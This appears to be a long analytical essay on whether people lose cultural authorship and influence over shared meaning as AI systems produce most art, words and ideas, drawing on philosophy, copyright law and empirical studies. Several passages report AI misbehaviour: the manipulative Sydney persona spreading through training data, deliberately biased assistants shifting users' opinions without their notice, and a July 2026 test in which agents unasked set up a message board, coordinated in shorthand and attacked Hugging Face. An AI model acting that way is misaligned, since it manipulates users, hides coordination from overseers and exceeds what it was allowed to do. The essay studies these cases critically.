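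A blog post, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), challenges the Office's division between prompting and editing, objecting that selecting, editing and adapting can't be separated from repeated prompting. Someone who tells a program to darken the sky, looks at the result and then asks for fewer clouds seems to be editing the picture in words. The Office's answer in Allen's case relies partly on how his version of Midjourney worked. It found no sign that his first 623 prompts affected how the program handled the 624th, so each time he could only accept the whole image or try again. It adds that the case doesn't concern models from early 2025 onwards, which let people revise an image in plain English. With those models, a patient user may control nearly as much as a person who edits by hand, and her place on the ladder should depend on what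 she decided.

Copyright also divides works for its own purpose. The appeals court explained that the law rewards authors so that the public gets more works, and that AI systems don't respond to such rewards. This is a good reason not to give a machine a copyright, but it has little to do with whether people lose something when machines make most of their songs. The rule also doesn't limit how many songs machines make. Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, describes the likely practical effect as "thin", since the person who used the AI can often be named as the author instead. Works that nobody owns may even spread faster, because they are free to copy.

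Copyright law differs most from cultural authorship in its treatment of ideas, which it doesn't protect. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains that a writer can have an AI system suggest ideas for a song or outline a book and still get full copyright, as long as the AI's output doesn't go directly into the work. So a novelist who writes out a chatbot's plot in her own sentences is legally the author, while someone who invents a new kind of story and has a chatbot write it may have no claim to the text. Both have decided part of what readers take up, and the inventor may well have more influence on later culture, so settling who holds the copyright wouldn't necessarily show who shapes the culture.

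### Danaher's argument about moral agency

If people move down the ladder from writing to prompting, or from prompting to listening, they lose control over what they and others read and hear. It isn't obvious why that should be bad for them, given that they may like the results better. The philosopher John Danaher (2019), in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, gives one possible reason. He distinguishes moral agents, who can understand moral rules and take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, whom others can help or harm but who don't set their own moral goals. Adults are both, and Danaher argues that AI will make them act less like agents and more like patients. One can set out his argument in five steps:

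1. Moral agency is a capacity that fades if people don't use it.
2. Robots and AI are removing the main occasions for using it.
3. So people will act less as moral agents and more as moral patients.
4. Moral agency underlies some of the central values of liberal societies.
5. So robots and AI threaten those values.

The first step rests on a footnote in which Danaher compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. He offers no evidence that moral judgement weakens in this way. For most of the argument, he needs only the weaker claim that people will use their agency less, even if the capacity stays intact. He says that people will never lose the status of moral agents, but that robots will push it into the background by reducing both the need and the desire to act.

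The second step covers three areas of life. Work lets people meet others' needs, support their families and develop virtues, but machines may end up doing most of it. A basic income would replace the wages, but people would no longer be earning the money. In government, officials may come to follow recommendations they can't understand or challenge. Danaher's example is an official who refuses someone welfare because an algorithm has flagged possible fraud. She still formally makes the decision, but she only approves the algorithm's result. That leaves private life, where people could look after their health, form relationships and "produce works of artistic beauty". Danaher thinks AI assistants threaten this area too, because people already rely on algorithms to find them partners and on devices to prompt them to exercise.

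The threat he describes arises only if machines close off all the major areas of human agency together. Losing one area wouldn't be enough. He accepts that people who no longer drive because of self-driving cars can use their agency elsewhere, perhaps more than before.

Danaher supports the fourth step with three points. In ancient Greek ethics and the traditions that followed it, a good life consists in exercising virtues such as courage and honesty. Liberal states limit coercion and grant rights to liberty because they regard citizens as agents. Much moral progress has consisted of recognizing the agency of people whom others had not regarded as agents, such as slaves and women. If a society's members seldom acted as agents, it could keep its constitution, but the reasons for its freedoms would seem less pressing.

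He ends by raising the objection that people can shape technology, so none of this has to happen. He hopes that is true, but thinks profit, the demand for efficient government and human psychology all work against it.

### Chan's reply

Berman Chan (2020), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, replies that Danaher makes two assumptions he needs to argue for, one of which is that AI will be friendly. If machines competed with people for resources, people would either have to resist, which would exercise their moral agency a great deal, or die, which would be a worse problem than passivity. This objection doesn't affect the reference case, which assumes people are safe and prosperous.

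Chan's other objection does affect it. Danaher needs most people to let AI run their private lives, but he shows only that they would be tempted to. Chan cites Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted for life. Many readers say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to live their own lives and have real traits of character. Such people might also refuse to let an assistant make all their decisions. Chan accepts that they might give in when the time came, but says Danaher has to show that they would.

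He is right about the burden of proof, but his own evidence is weak. The thought experiment involves a single decision about a whole life, whereas people usually hand things over to machines in small steps. They can accept every step even if they would reject the outcome. Someone who would never plug into Nozick's machine may still let an app choose their songs, one after another.

Artists' behavior so far is inconclusive. Human artists have withdrawn from the stock image marketplace and from Pixiv, but competition could explain this as easily as temptation, and artists who stop uploading may still draw at home. Musicians on Deezer have not withdrawn. In the reference case, human output has doubled, so most people who want to create have evidently not given up.

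### Does the argument carry over to art?

Danaher includes art in the last refuge of agency, but his examples of how machines invade that refuge are dating, fitness and sex robots. To apply his argument to art, someone would have to show that making art exercises moral agency and that other activities couldn't easily take its place.

Some art exercises moral agency. A novelist who writes about a murderer has to understand him without excusing him, and a protest singer has to stand by what she sings. But composing a waltz takes a different kind of skill and judgement, and a brilliant composer can be a coward in the rest of his life. A nurse who has never made any art may use her moral agency throughout her working day. If machines composed all the waltzes but people still worked as nurses, Danaher's fourth step would give no cause for alarm.

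The argument applies better to public discussion. People who argue about a law have to find reasons, face objections and sometimes admit that they were wrong, and liberal states rely on citizens who can do this. If AI systems wrote nearly all the arguments and people only picked the ones they liked, people would lose practice at these skills, which are closer to moral agency than painting is, though they might also be better informed. The harm would depend on whether choosing among good arguments still exercised their judgement, as a judge's work does, or whether they soon picked whatever agreed with them.

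An argument about creative skill would need fewer assumptions. Violinists get worse if they stop practising, and fewer people will practise for years if hardly anyone will listen. This is a real loss for people who would have become good, but it doesn't affect people who would never have played, and it doesn't show that a free society needs violinists.

### The objection that most people are already audiences

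Most people have never made anything that strangers took up. A farm worker in 1700 sang songs of unknown origin and heard sermons someone else had written. Office workers in 2020 watched series by a few hundred screenwriters they would never meet. If cultural authorship means deciding what others take up, both had almost none, so people like them would have almost none to lose in the reference case. A viewer gives up no control when a machine rather than a screenwriter writes her series, and the result may suit her better. The losers are the few people who were authors or would have become authors, and a society shouldn't withhold a benefit from everyone to protect the status of a small and often privileged group.

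Manovich says that few people draw, sing or play an instrument, and that photography is the only truly popular artistic activity, largely because phones have cameras. He gives no figures, and his claim about singing is hard to believe, since people often sing at events such as birthday parties. His main aim is to explain why people see machine-made art as a threat. In his view, the Romantic period taught Europeans to regard art as the highest human activity, whereas Aristotle had treated making as one part of a good life alongside friendship, contemplation and politics. If AI ended art's special status, he says, this would be "Not a loss, but a correction" that returned people to a broader idea of living well.

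The most direct of three replies is that ordinary people are authors too, because culture includes much more than published works. They coin nicknames, change recipes, tell family stories, make up games for their children and argue about football. Other people take these up, even if only five or ten, and some spread further. Manovich likewise thinks everyday creativity is far more common than art, and notes that the fashion industry adopts ways of dressing that young people have invented. By this definition, the farm worker of 1700 was probably an author several times a week.

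This reply refutes the claim that only a few people have any authorship to lose, but it also makes the loss less certain. The reference case describes who makes books, songs, films, pictures and essays, and the people in it may go on joking and cooking as before. They lose everyday authorship only if machines also enter everyday talk, for example if people spend their evenings with AI companions or let an assistant write their birthday speeches. The table does not cover whether this happens.

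Another reply is that people take part in culture through others like them who control its content. Someone from a small town may feel that a novelist who grew up there has spoken for her, though she had no control over what the book says. The novelist knows what it is like to be a child in that town, to be poor there or to bury a parent, and the book draws partly on experiences the two women share.

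Part of this is only pride in strangers' work, which is a weak basis for claiming to have lost something. People could equally be proud of machines that humans built and trained on human writing, and some regard machine culture as the heir of human culture. The stronger part is about who knows and cares what a group's life is like. A Welsh speaker has good reason to want some authors to be Welsh speakers, since outsiders tend to miss things or get them wrong. For humanity as a whole, the reason is less clear. A machine that has read millions of diaries might describe grief more accurately than most novelists, but it hasn't lost anyone, and many readers would care about that. How much this matters depends on how much audiences want to hear from someone who has lived through such things, which seems to vary by field; buyers of stock pictures, for example, hardly seem to care.

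The last reply is that an opportunity can be worth having even if one never uses it. Most citizens never stand for parliament, yet a law that barred them from standing would wrong them. Similarly, a twelve-year-old who will never write a song that catches on may still benefit from living in a culture where she could.

In the reference case, she has as much right to write songs as her grandmother had, but her prospects are worse. Twice as many human works share 5% of people's total attention, so if that total is unchanged, the average human work gets one-fortieth of the attention it used to. If as many new ideas and styles catch on as before, each human work is one two-hundredth as likely to start one, so a chance of one in 10,000 would become one in two million.

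A smaller chance of becoming a songwriter may matter even to somebody who would never have tried, though the chance was always tiny and she may not notice the change. Children and their parents make plans partly around what people like them can become, and a society may treat its members differently if it expects nothing new from them. It also matters why the chance shrank. If listeners prefer machine-made songs, a songwriter has lost a competition, as unsuccessful songwriters always have, but if companies rank those songs first because they are cheaper to supply, she also has a complaint about fairness.

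The objection is therefore right that the most direct loss falls on a small group, but other people lose something too. For most of them, the loss is moderate and depends on whether machines also take over their conversations.

### Composing when a machine could do it

Some people who stay at the top of the ladder may still feel that they have lost something if a machine could do the same work as well. In Iain M. Banks's novel *Look to Windward* (2000), Ziller is a celebrated composer on an artificial world run by an AI called Hub. He asks Hub whether it could write music in his style that nobody could tell from his own, and Hub says it could. When he asks why he should still compose, Hub answers that he gets a sense of achievement, and that listeners care whether a machine or one of their own kind wrote the piece. It compares him to a mountaineer who struggles to a summit because he wants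 the climb, though he could have flown there like the people he finds picnicking at the top.

Ziller keeps every part of authorship on the ladder. He decides every note, means it and answers for it, so the existence of a machine that could match him takes away none of his authorship. He also has a large and eager audience, unlike the average composer in the reference case. He belongs to a different species from most of his listeners, so their sense that he is more like them than Hub is must come from something other than biology, perhaps the fact that he has one body and one life to devote to the music.

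The comparison with climbing explains why people might keep making things for the sake of making them, but it works less well for people who make things to reach others. A climber has reached the summit even if nobody hears of it, whereas someone who writes an essay against a war wants people to read it and oppose the war. If they don't, she has failed, however much she enjoyed writing it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalizes Ziller's question in *Deep Utopia* (2024) by asking what purpose people could have if machines could do everything they need done. They could set themselves artificial goals, as players do in games whose rules forbid the easy way to win. He also considers purposes that come from other people's wishes and from shared traditions, which may require a particular person to do something herself. If the woman's family want to hear her own song about her grandmother's boat,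 a machine can't give it to them, even if it writes a better one. Her family's wish gives her a reason to write the song that doesn't depend on pretending or making up a rule, though it gives her no influence over what strangers sing.

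## Influence over shared meaning

Shared meaning is the common stock of words, concepts, stories and standards that people use to work out what has happened to them, whether it matters and whether someone is to blame. The members of a group may be free to say anything and yet add so little to this stock that they have to describe their own lives in other people's terms. A woman can publish a song about her grandmother's boat wherever she likes, for example, without changing what anyone else understands by grief or home.

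### Hermeneutical marginalization

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker named this condition hermeneutical (interpretive) marginalization. People suffer it when they have a smaller part than others in making the concepts their society uses to understand some important area of life. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who resigned from a job at Cornell University in the 1970s after repeated sexual advances from a professor. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she was embarrassed and had no accepted term for what he had done, so she said her reasons were personal, and the officials turned her down. Women who took up her case found that they had similar stories, and at one of their meetings they chose the phrase "sexual harassment".

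Wood was free to speak, but she lacked a concept that the officials would have recognized, largely because men held most of the positions in law, politics and journalism from which new concepts spread. Freedom of speech let the women coin the phrase, but it was not enough to give them one before they organized.

Fricker distinguishes marginalization from the injustice that can follow from it. Members of a group may have little say in making a society's shared concepts and suffer no harm, if those concepts happen to fit their experiences. The injustice occurs when someone can't understand or explain an important part of her life because people like her had too little say. Fricker doesn't count people who withdraw by choice, such as a hermit tired of society, as marginalized, because they could have taken part.

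In the reference case, people start one in a hundred of the ideas and styles that spread, so humanity as a whole participates far less than machines do. But Fricker meant her notion for groups within humanity. The men in her example had concepts that suited their own experiences, and some of them benefited when women had no word for harassment. A machine that feels and wants nothing has no experiences for its concepts to suit, and it gains nothing from a gap in human concepts. It may even describe human life well, since it learned from human writing. If its concepts do fit human life badly, a likely reason is that they suit the company that trained it. In that case, some people are marginalizing others through a machine, and Fricker's notion applies unchanged.

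The exclusion of hermits, who opt out by choice, does not clearly apply to humanity in the reference case. People may have preferred machine-made stories all along, but nobody chose that humanity should stop making its own concepts, and someone born fifty years later had no part even in the small choices that led there. If she has something new to say about her life but hardly anyone listens to people any more, she is in much the same position as Wood, although nobody set out to exclude her.

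### How human hosts limited harmful ideas

Whether the loss of influence would do harm depends partly on what has kept culture tolerable so far. Kulveit and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation, in which ideas, practices and values compete, and some spread while others die out. Until now, an idea has lasted only if people (its "hosts") remembered it, repeated it and taught it to others.

Because ideas needed people to spread them, there was a limit to how much they could harm those people. Useful ideas such as recipes, crafts and money often spread because the communities that used them did well. Harmful ideas could also spread, by exploiting people's weaknesses or by coercion, but they usually had to benefit the people who held them in some way, and an idea that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others.

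AI systems can write down an idea, rephrase it, recommend it and discuss it with millions of people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this changes which ideas survive. An idea may spread because AI systems can easily process it and pass it on, whether or not it benefits people. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Users could then get similar behaviour from other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. People did much of the spreading, but the character survived partly because language models reproduce it easily.

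AI could also speed up cultural change. A system could test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory and keep the most convincing ones. People have usually learned to resist new dangers slowly, as they did with spam email, and might not have time to learn before the next version appeared. In the extreme case, an ideology hostile to human beings could keep spreading among AI systems after it had ruined its human believers.

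Kulveit and colleagues admit that the old limit on harmful ideas was never very strict. It protected the people who held an idea better than the people the idea harmed, so a society could hold slaves for centuries and prosper. It also worked partly through the failure of whole communities, which hurt the people living in them. AI would therefore remove a weak protection, but even weak protection against the worst ideas may be worth a lot.

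Consumer choice still protects people from some ideas. Companies changed their chatbots to suppress Sydney, presumably because customers and newspapers disliked it. As long as people pay for AI systems and can stop using them, ideas that people find unpleasant will be at a disadvantage. This holds in the reference case, where machines make works for people who mostly enjoy them. Consumer choice gives less protection against harmful ideas that people enjoy, and none against ideas that circulate mainly among machines.

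### Production, selection and conversation

People have produced ideas, selected among them and discussed them with one another. In Sahoo's three displacements, machines take over these roles. Human creators lose income and audiences because machine-made works are cheap and can suit each person's tastes. Sahoo thinks the most profound change would be AI companions, therapists and mentors replacing human conversation partners, because values would then develop without the experience of other human beings.

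Most AI systems that select cultural content don't create any. As Brinkmann and colleagues explain, a recommender may suggest a book to one reader because another with similar tastes liked it, which influences which works survive without adding new ones. Newer systems both select and create. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture, and leave open how this affects diversity. Sahoo is more confident about the influence of recommendation algorithms, saying they have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. The only source Sahoo cites for this is from 2014, which is weak support for such a large claim.

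The history of the term "sexual harassment" suggests why conversation may matter more than the other two. The phrase came out of a meeting at which women discovered that they had similar experiences. If each had instead told her story to an AI companion, it might have comforted her and even suggested a good phrase, but she wouldn't have learned that the woman in the next office had the same story. On the other hand, a companion used by millions of women might have detected the pattern years earlier and given all of them the same phrase in a week. The effect of such systems depends largely on whether they put people in touch with one another or keep each conversation private.

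### A toy model of the common stock

A simple model shows how quickly small replacements could add up. It is a toy: the numbers are invented, and every word, concept, story or standard in the common stock counts as one item. At the start all items come from people. In each period, a fraction m of the human-origin items gives way to machine-origin ones, and a fraction u of the machine-origin items gives way to human-origin ones. Then:

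> Next human share = (1 − m) × current share + u × (1 − current share)

With m = 0.3 and u = 0, people keep 70% of their remaining items in each period, so after five periods they have 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With u = 0.05, the share falls more slowly and settles at u / (m + u) = 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%. In the last column of the table, u equals a quarter of the current human share, because people may find it harder to replace machine-made items once they have grown up among them.

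| Periods | u = 0 | u = 0.05 | u = 0.25 × human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 38% | 44% |
| 5 | 17% | 24% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 15% | 18% |
| Long run | 0% | 14% | 0% |

People do best in the last column for the first ten periods, but their share there eventually falls to nothing. In the long run, a small but steady supply of human ideas keeps the human share higher than a large supply that shrinks along with that share. Someone who compared the shares after five periods would wrongly conclude that the world in the last column was safer.

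If both rates stay constant, the long-run human share depends only on the ratio of m to u. If both rates were a tenth as large, the human share would still end up at 14%, but it would take about ten times as long. People would keep half the stock only if u equaled m, meaning that they replaced machine-made items at the same rate as machines replaced theirs.

The model tracks where items come from, which isn't the same as people's share of influence. Once the human share settles at 14%, about 4% of the stock switches from human to machine origin each period and about 4% switches back, so people account for half of this exchange although only a seventh of the stock is of human origin. The model also ignores what people do with an item after a machine introduces it. Nobody has measured m or u for any real culture, but researchers have studied several of the ways machine-origin items reach people.

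### Words that people learned from chatbots

Words are the easiest items to follow. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) collects estimates for scientific writing, based on words such as "delve" and "meticulous" that ChatGPT uses far more often than people do. Scientists had used a language model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts in the medical database PubMed. By September 2024, models had modified an estimated 22% of the content of computer science papers. But scientists who paste in a chatbot's paragraph may never use its words in speech, so writing alone can't show that people have learned anything from chatbots.

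Unscripted speech is a better test. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since revised with data up to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes after filtering out scripted ones. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. They based the estimate on other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

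In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%) between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, although the education result could more easily be due to chance, and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates.

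*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also studied unscripted speech and reached a more cautious conclusion. It found a moderate shift towards some AI-favoured words but no significant rise in "delve", and it notes that we can't know for certain how speech would have changed without language models. Yakura and colleagues constructed their comparison to address this problem, but it can fail if ChatGPT also affected the comparison words.

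In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about its choice of words. The test came minutes after the game, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

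People pick up words from other people in the same way, and chatbots don't seem to influence them unusually strongly. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, compared real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages with conversations between people. Users adapted their style to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another, while ChatGPT adapted to its users far more. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI* (2026) studied language learners talking to an AI system and to human partners. The AI used more than twice as many words that were new to the conversation as the human partners did. After accounting for that and for how much the learners talked, the study found no reliable difference between AI and human partners in how many words learners adopted. However, among learners who met the partner second, those with the AI adopted more words (4.6 on average, against 2.6).

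A popular chatbot can affect the word choices of hundreds of millions of people, whereas a friend who likes the word "delve" affects a few dozen. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a speaker who never gave up a favoured word spread it much further when placed at the centre of a network than when placed at random. The word reached even people who had never met the central speaker.

"Delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell below the level estimated for a world without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in a sample covering all subjects. By then the press had publicized it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. In the terms of the toy model, people replaced a machine's word with their own. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common, perhaps because fewer people associate them with AI.

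It is also unclear whether the spread of these words counts as the machine's influence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* reports evidence that the overuse comes from a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. If so, the rise of "delve" partly reflects the preferences of a fairly small number of raters, which passed through ChatGPT into the speech of podcast hosts.

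A new synonym for "explore" hardly changes how anyone understands life. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), which applies a linguist's theory of language change to AI, argues that language models change which expressions people encounter, but speakers still choose among them. A claim that language is becoming less diverse therefore requires evidence that people are giving up the alternatives. Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids. These studies show that machines can add to the shared vocabulary without people noticing, but not that people have lost the ability to add to it themselves.

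### Writing aids, opinions and narrower ideas

Writing assistants affect ideas more directly, because they suggest what to say next. *Reactive Writers* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who had written with an assistant that pushed one side of an issue, and on an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. According to the study, people accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas the assistant had selected. They often didn't notice its influence and felt in full control. The study compares this with how newspapers influence which issues the public considers important, even when readers make up their own minds about them.

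An earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), measured the effect on opinions by asking 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one answer. Their texts shifted towards the favoured answer, according to 500 independent judges, and so did their responses to a survey afterwards. Researchers deliberately biased the assistant in both studies, so the results show the effects a biased assistant can have, but not the effects of an ordinary one.

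Assistants can also change how others understand a writer. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), a set of studies with 1,501 writers and 10,017 readers, found that AI help gave readers a different impression of the writers and their views. This is close to Fricker's concern, since a person may say what she wanted to say and others may still misjudge who she is.

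Some of the evidence on narrowing concerns relations between human cultures. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) studied people from different countries writing with the same assistant. According to the summary in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Indian participants described their own festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. An Indian writer who describes Diwali as it would look to a foreign visitor has lost some influence over what Diwali means, mainly to the Western writers whose texts the model was trained on. If this is typical, many cultures could lose their influence even while overall human influence, as measured, stayed high.

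Guilbeault and colleagues cite two 2026 studies suggesting that AI narrows the range of topics scientists explore while helping them finish established lines of work faster. Scientists may be choosing topics that have plenty of data, since AI tools work well on those. It is hard to say whether this is a loss of human influence, because scientists choose the tools and the topics. There is more reason for concern if young researchers can no longer get attention for questions that the tools handle badly.

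### Persuasion by AI

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a human, without knowing which. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI systems moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, had been paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

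Speed and volume explain much of the difference. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Conversations with more checkable factual claims changed people's minds more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could barely tell when a partner had given them false information. Much of AI's strength here seems to come from the number of claims it can produce.

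In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects add up.

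These results are limited evidence about influence over shared meaning. People had chosen the ten proposals, written the scales and told the AI systems which side to argue. Someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a scale about immigration policy still understands immigration in the researchers' terms. To affect shared meaning, a persuader would have to change which questions people ask or the words they use to ask them. An AI system that can change opinions might well do that too, but the experiments didn't test it. A campaign that uses AI to win votes is also still a human campaign, so the experiments don't settle whether the influence belongs to the AI systems or to the people directing them.

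### Forums where machines talk to one another

Machines might also develop a culture among themselves. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, but for AI agents, which are programs that can act online on someone's behalf. The agents post and reply while people look on. Their posts are weak evidence of an independent machine culture, because people set up the agents and can tell them what to post.

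Guilbeault and colleagues describe a less staged case from July 2026. During a test, AI agents from OpenAI found one another, set up a message board without being asked, and used abbreviated messages to work together. The episode ended with an attack on the company Hugging Face. The agents' shorthand served a purpose within the group, as slang does among colleagues, and they could keep it in use without any human users.

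Neither case is much evidence about human culture so far. A phrase that circulates only among agents doesn't change the meanings people share. It begins to matter if newspapers quote it, if it enters the training data of models that people talk to, or if agents use terms like it to make decisions about people who can't understand them. If a bank's software classed a customer by a category that agents had invented, she would be in a worse position than Wood, since even the bank's staff might not know the concept.

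### Strategies that people learned from machines

Machine ideas can also improve people's skills while leaving them fully in charge of what they have learned. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,155 participants, who collected points by choosing ten moves through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger gains, but people dislike losses and rarely tried it.

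The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were computer programs trained on 1,000 networks. Later generations were all human. Each player in them saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and then recorded their own moves for the next generation. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

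In the all-human populations, only one of 600 participants discovered the best strategy. In the mixed populations, human players learned it from the machines, and in 9 of the 15 populations they passed it on to the last generation, long after the machines had gone. Players in the later generations of mixed populations earned about 309 points more on average than those in all-human ones. Between 30% and 50% of them could also explain the strategy in writing, so they weren't merely copying moves.

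One can reasonably call this enrichment, since people gained an idea they almost never found on their own, understood it and taught it to others. But by the last generation, every player in the mixed populations had learned from a chain of teachers that began with a machine. If we count by origin, machines had completely displaced human strategies, and the human share in the toy model would be zero.

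The machines supplied the new strategy, but people did all the selecting and transmitting after the first generation. They chose whom to learn from, kept the strategy because it helped them and could have dropped it. Kulveit and colleagues say this reliance on people made culture fairly safe in the past, and it still worked when the idea came from a machine. So the source of an idea seems to matter less for safety than whether people can understand it, compare it with others and give it up.

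The result may not extend to all of culture. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, a machine's discovery lasts among people if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to learn and visibly better than what they had. The players could see one another's scores. Go also has winners, which helps explain why Go players learned from AlphaGo and then developed moves of their own. But a way of mourning or an idea of a good marriage has no score. People would have to judge those by standards that are also part of shared meaning, and machines might have helped to form those standards. The researchers also mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a machine whose discoveries haven't yet given people new intuitions. When people can use a machine's answers but can't learn how to reach them, they come to depend on the machine.

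### Whether the loss would hide itself

Sahoo argues that people would not notice if they lost their influence over culture. Workers notice when they can't find a job, and voters notice when their votes stop counting. But culture shapes what people want, including what they want from culture. If machines gradually changed what people find beautiful or worth protecting, people would see only that their tastes had changed. They would judge the new culture by standards they had learned from it and find it satisfactory. Sahoo therefore calls the loss self-concealing, and defines "memetic capture" as the process in which AI takes over culture and people can no longer recognize that it has.

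Taken strictly, the claim fits every possible observation, so it gives no reason to believe that this particular loss has happened. If people in the reference case say they are content, that counts as evidence of how thoroughly machines have formed their wishes, and if they complain, the process is merely incomplete. The same reasoning could show that any popular change was a hidden disaster, including the spread of literacy or the end of arranged marriage.

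Sahoo can't quite mean the claim that strictly, because the same paper proposes an index to measure the loss. It is more plausible that people living through the change tend not to notice it, though someone who compares records from different times could. Several findings support this, each showing people missing something that researchers could measure. Only 3% of participants noticed the chatbot's choice of words in the guessing game, and the people in *Reactive Writers* felt in control while choosing from an assistant's ideas. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments in which small errors of judgement grew as people worked with AI repeatedly, without participants noticing its part in the change.

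The weaker version can also be tested. If it is right, heavy AI users should be worse than others at spotting AI's influence and less inclined to object to it, even when both groups see the same evidence. If heavy users were better at spotting it because they are familiar with AI's output, that would count against the claim. The history of "delve" already counts against it somewhat, since people noticed the word, made fun of it and then used it less. But a fashionable word is much easier to notice than a change in what people expect from friendship.

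A cultural change that people fail to notice is not necessarily a loss. Culture formed people's wishes long before there were machines. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western view of individual freedom as a main source of a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies, and few people who hold it feel captured. Showing that machine-formed wishes are worse requires a further reason. One possible reason is that they make people lonelier, sicker or less able to look after one another, which researchers can check without relying on whether people approve of their culture. Another is that wishes are more truly people's own if people helped to form them, but this assumes that participation matters in itself and will not convince someone who doubts that.

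Self-concealment is therefore better as an explanation of why people might fail to correct a loss than as evidence of one. It is still a reason to act early. Sahoo proposes that citizen assemblies decide what they want from each new kind of AI product before companies release it, so that the product can't have changed their wishes. Even if the assemblies couldn't forbid anything, they would leave a record of what people had wanted to keep under their own control. Later generations could read it and decide that they no longer cared, but they would know that something had changed.

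## Whether human art in niches is enough

People who no longer shape most of the common culture may still keep up small parts of it in niches, which are limited settings where human-made work continues and people value it, though it has little effect outside. A poetry circle that refuses AI text would be a niche, as would a theatre whose audience comes to see live actors. Much human art in the reference case probably survives this way, since 2 million human works share 5% of people's attention.

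Some niches are lively and others are nearly dead, and a count of works doesn't tell them apart. Three tests are more useful:

- Succession: newcomers learn the work well enough to replace the people who stop.
- Standards: members decide for themselves what counts as good work.
- Reach: the work can still change what happens outside.

A niche passes the test of reach if outsiders can still come across its work, understand it and take it up. This test is consistent with the definition because a niche with little effect now can have a large one later. Jazz began in a few neighbourhoods in New Orleans, and hip-hop began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s.

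A niche can keep a craft going without giving artists control over its standards. Painters who work only for tourists, for example, may train plenty of apprentices, but their customers decide what counts as good work.

### Indigenous cultures in North America

Kulveit and colleagues chose the Indigenous cultures of North America to show that a culture can be productive and marginal at the same time. As evidence of productivity, they cite a 2013 collection on Indigenous people in cities, which Evelyn Peters edited with the Métis scholar Chris Andersen. There is other evidence that these cultures are productive. The Institute of American Indian Arts in Santa Fe has trained Native artists since 1962, and many communities decide which songs and designs outsiders may see or copy. Some work also reaches international audiences. In 2024 Jeffrey Gibson, who is Choctaw and Cherokee, became the first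 Indigenous artist to represent the United States at the Venice Biennale with a solo show.

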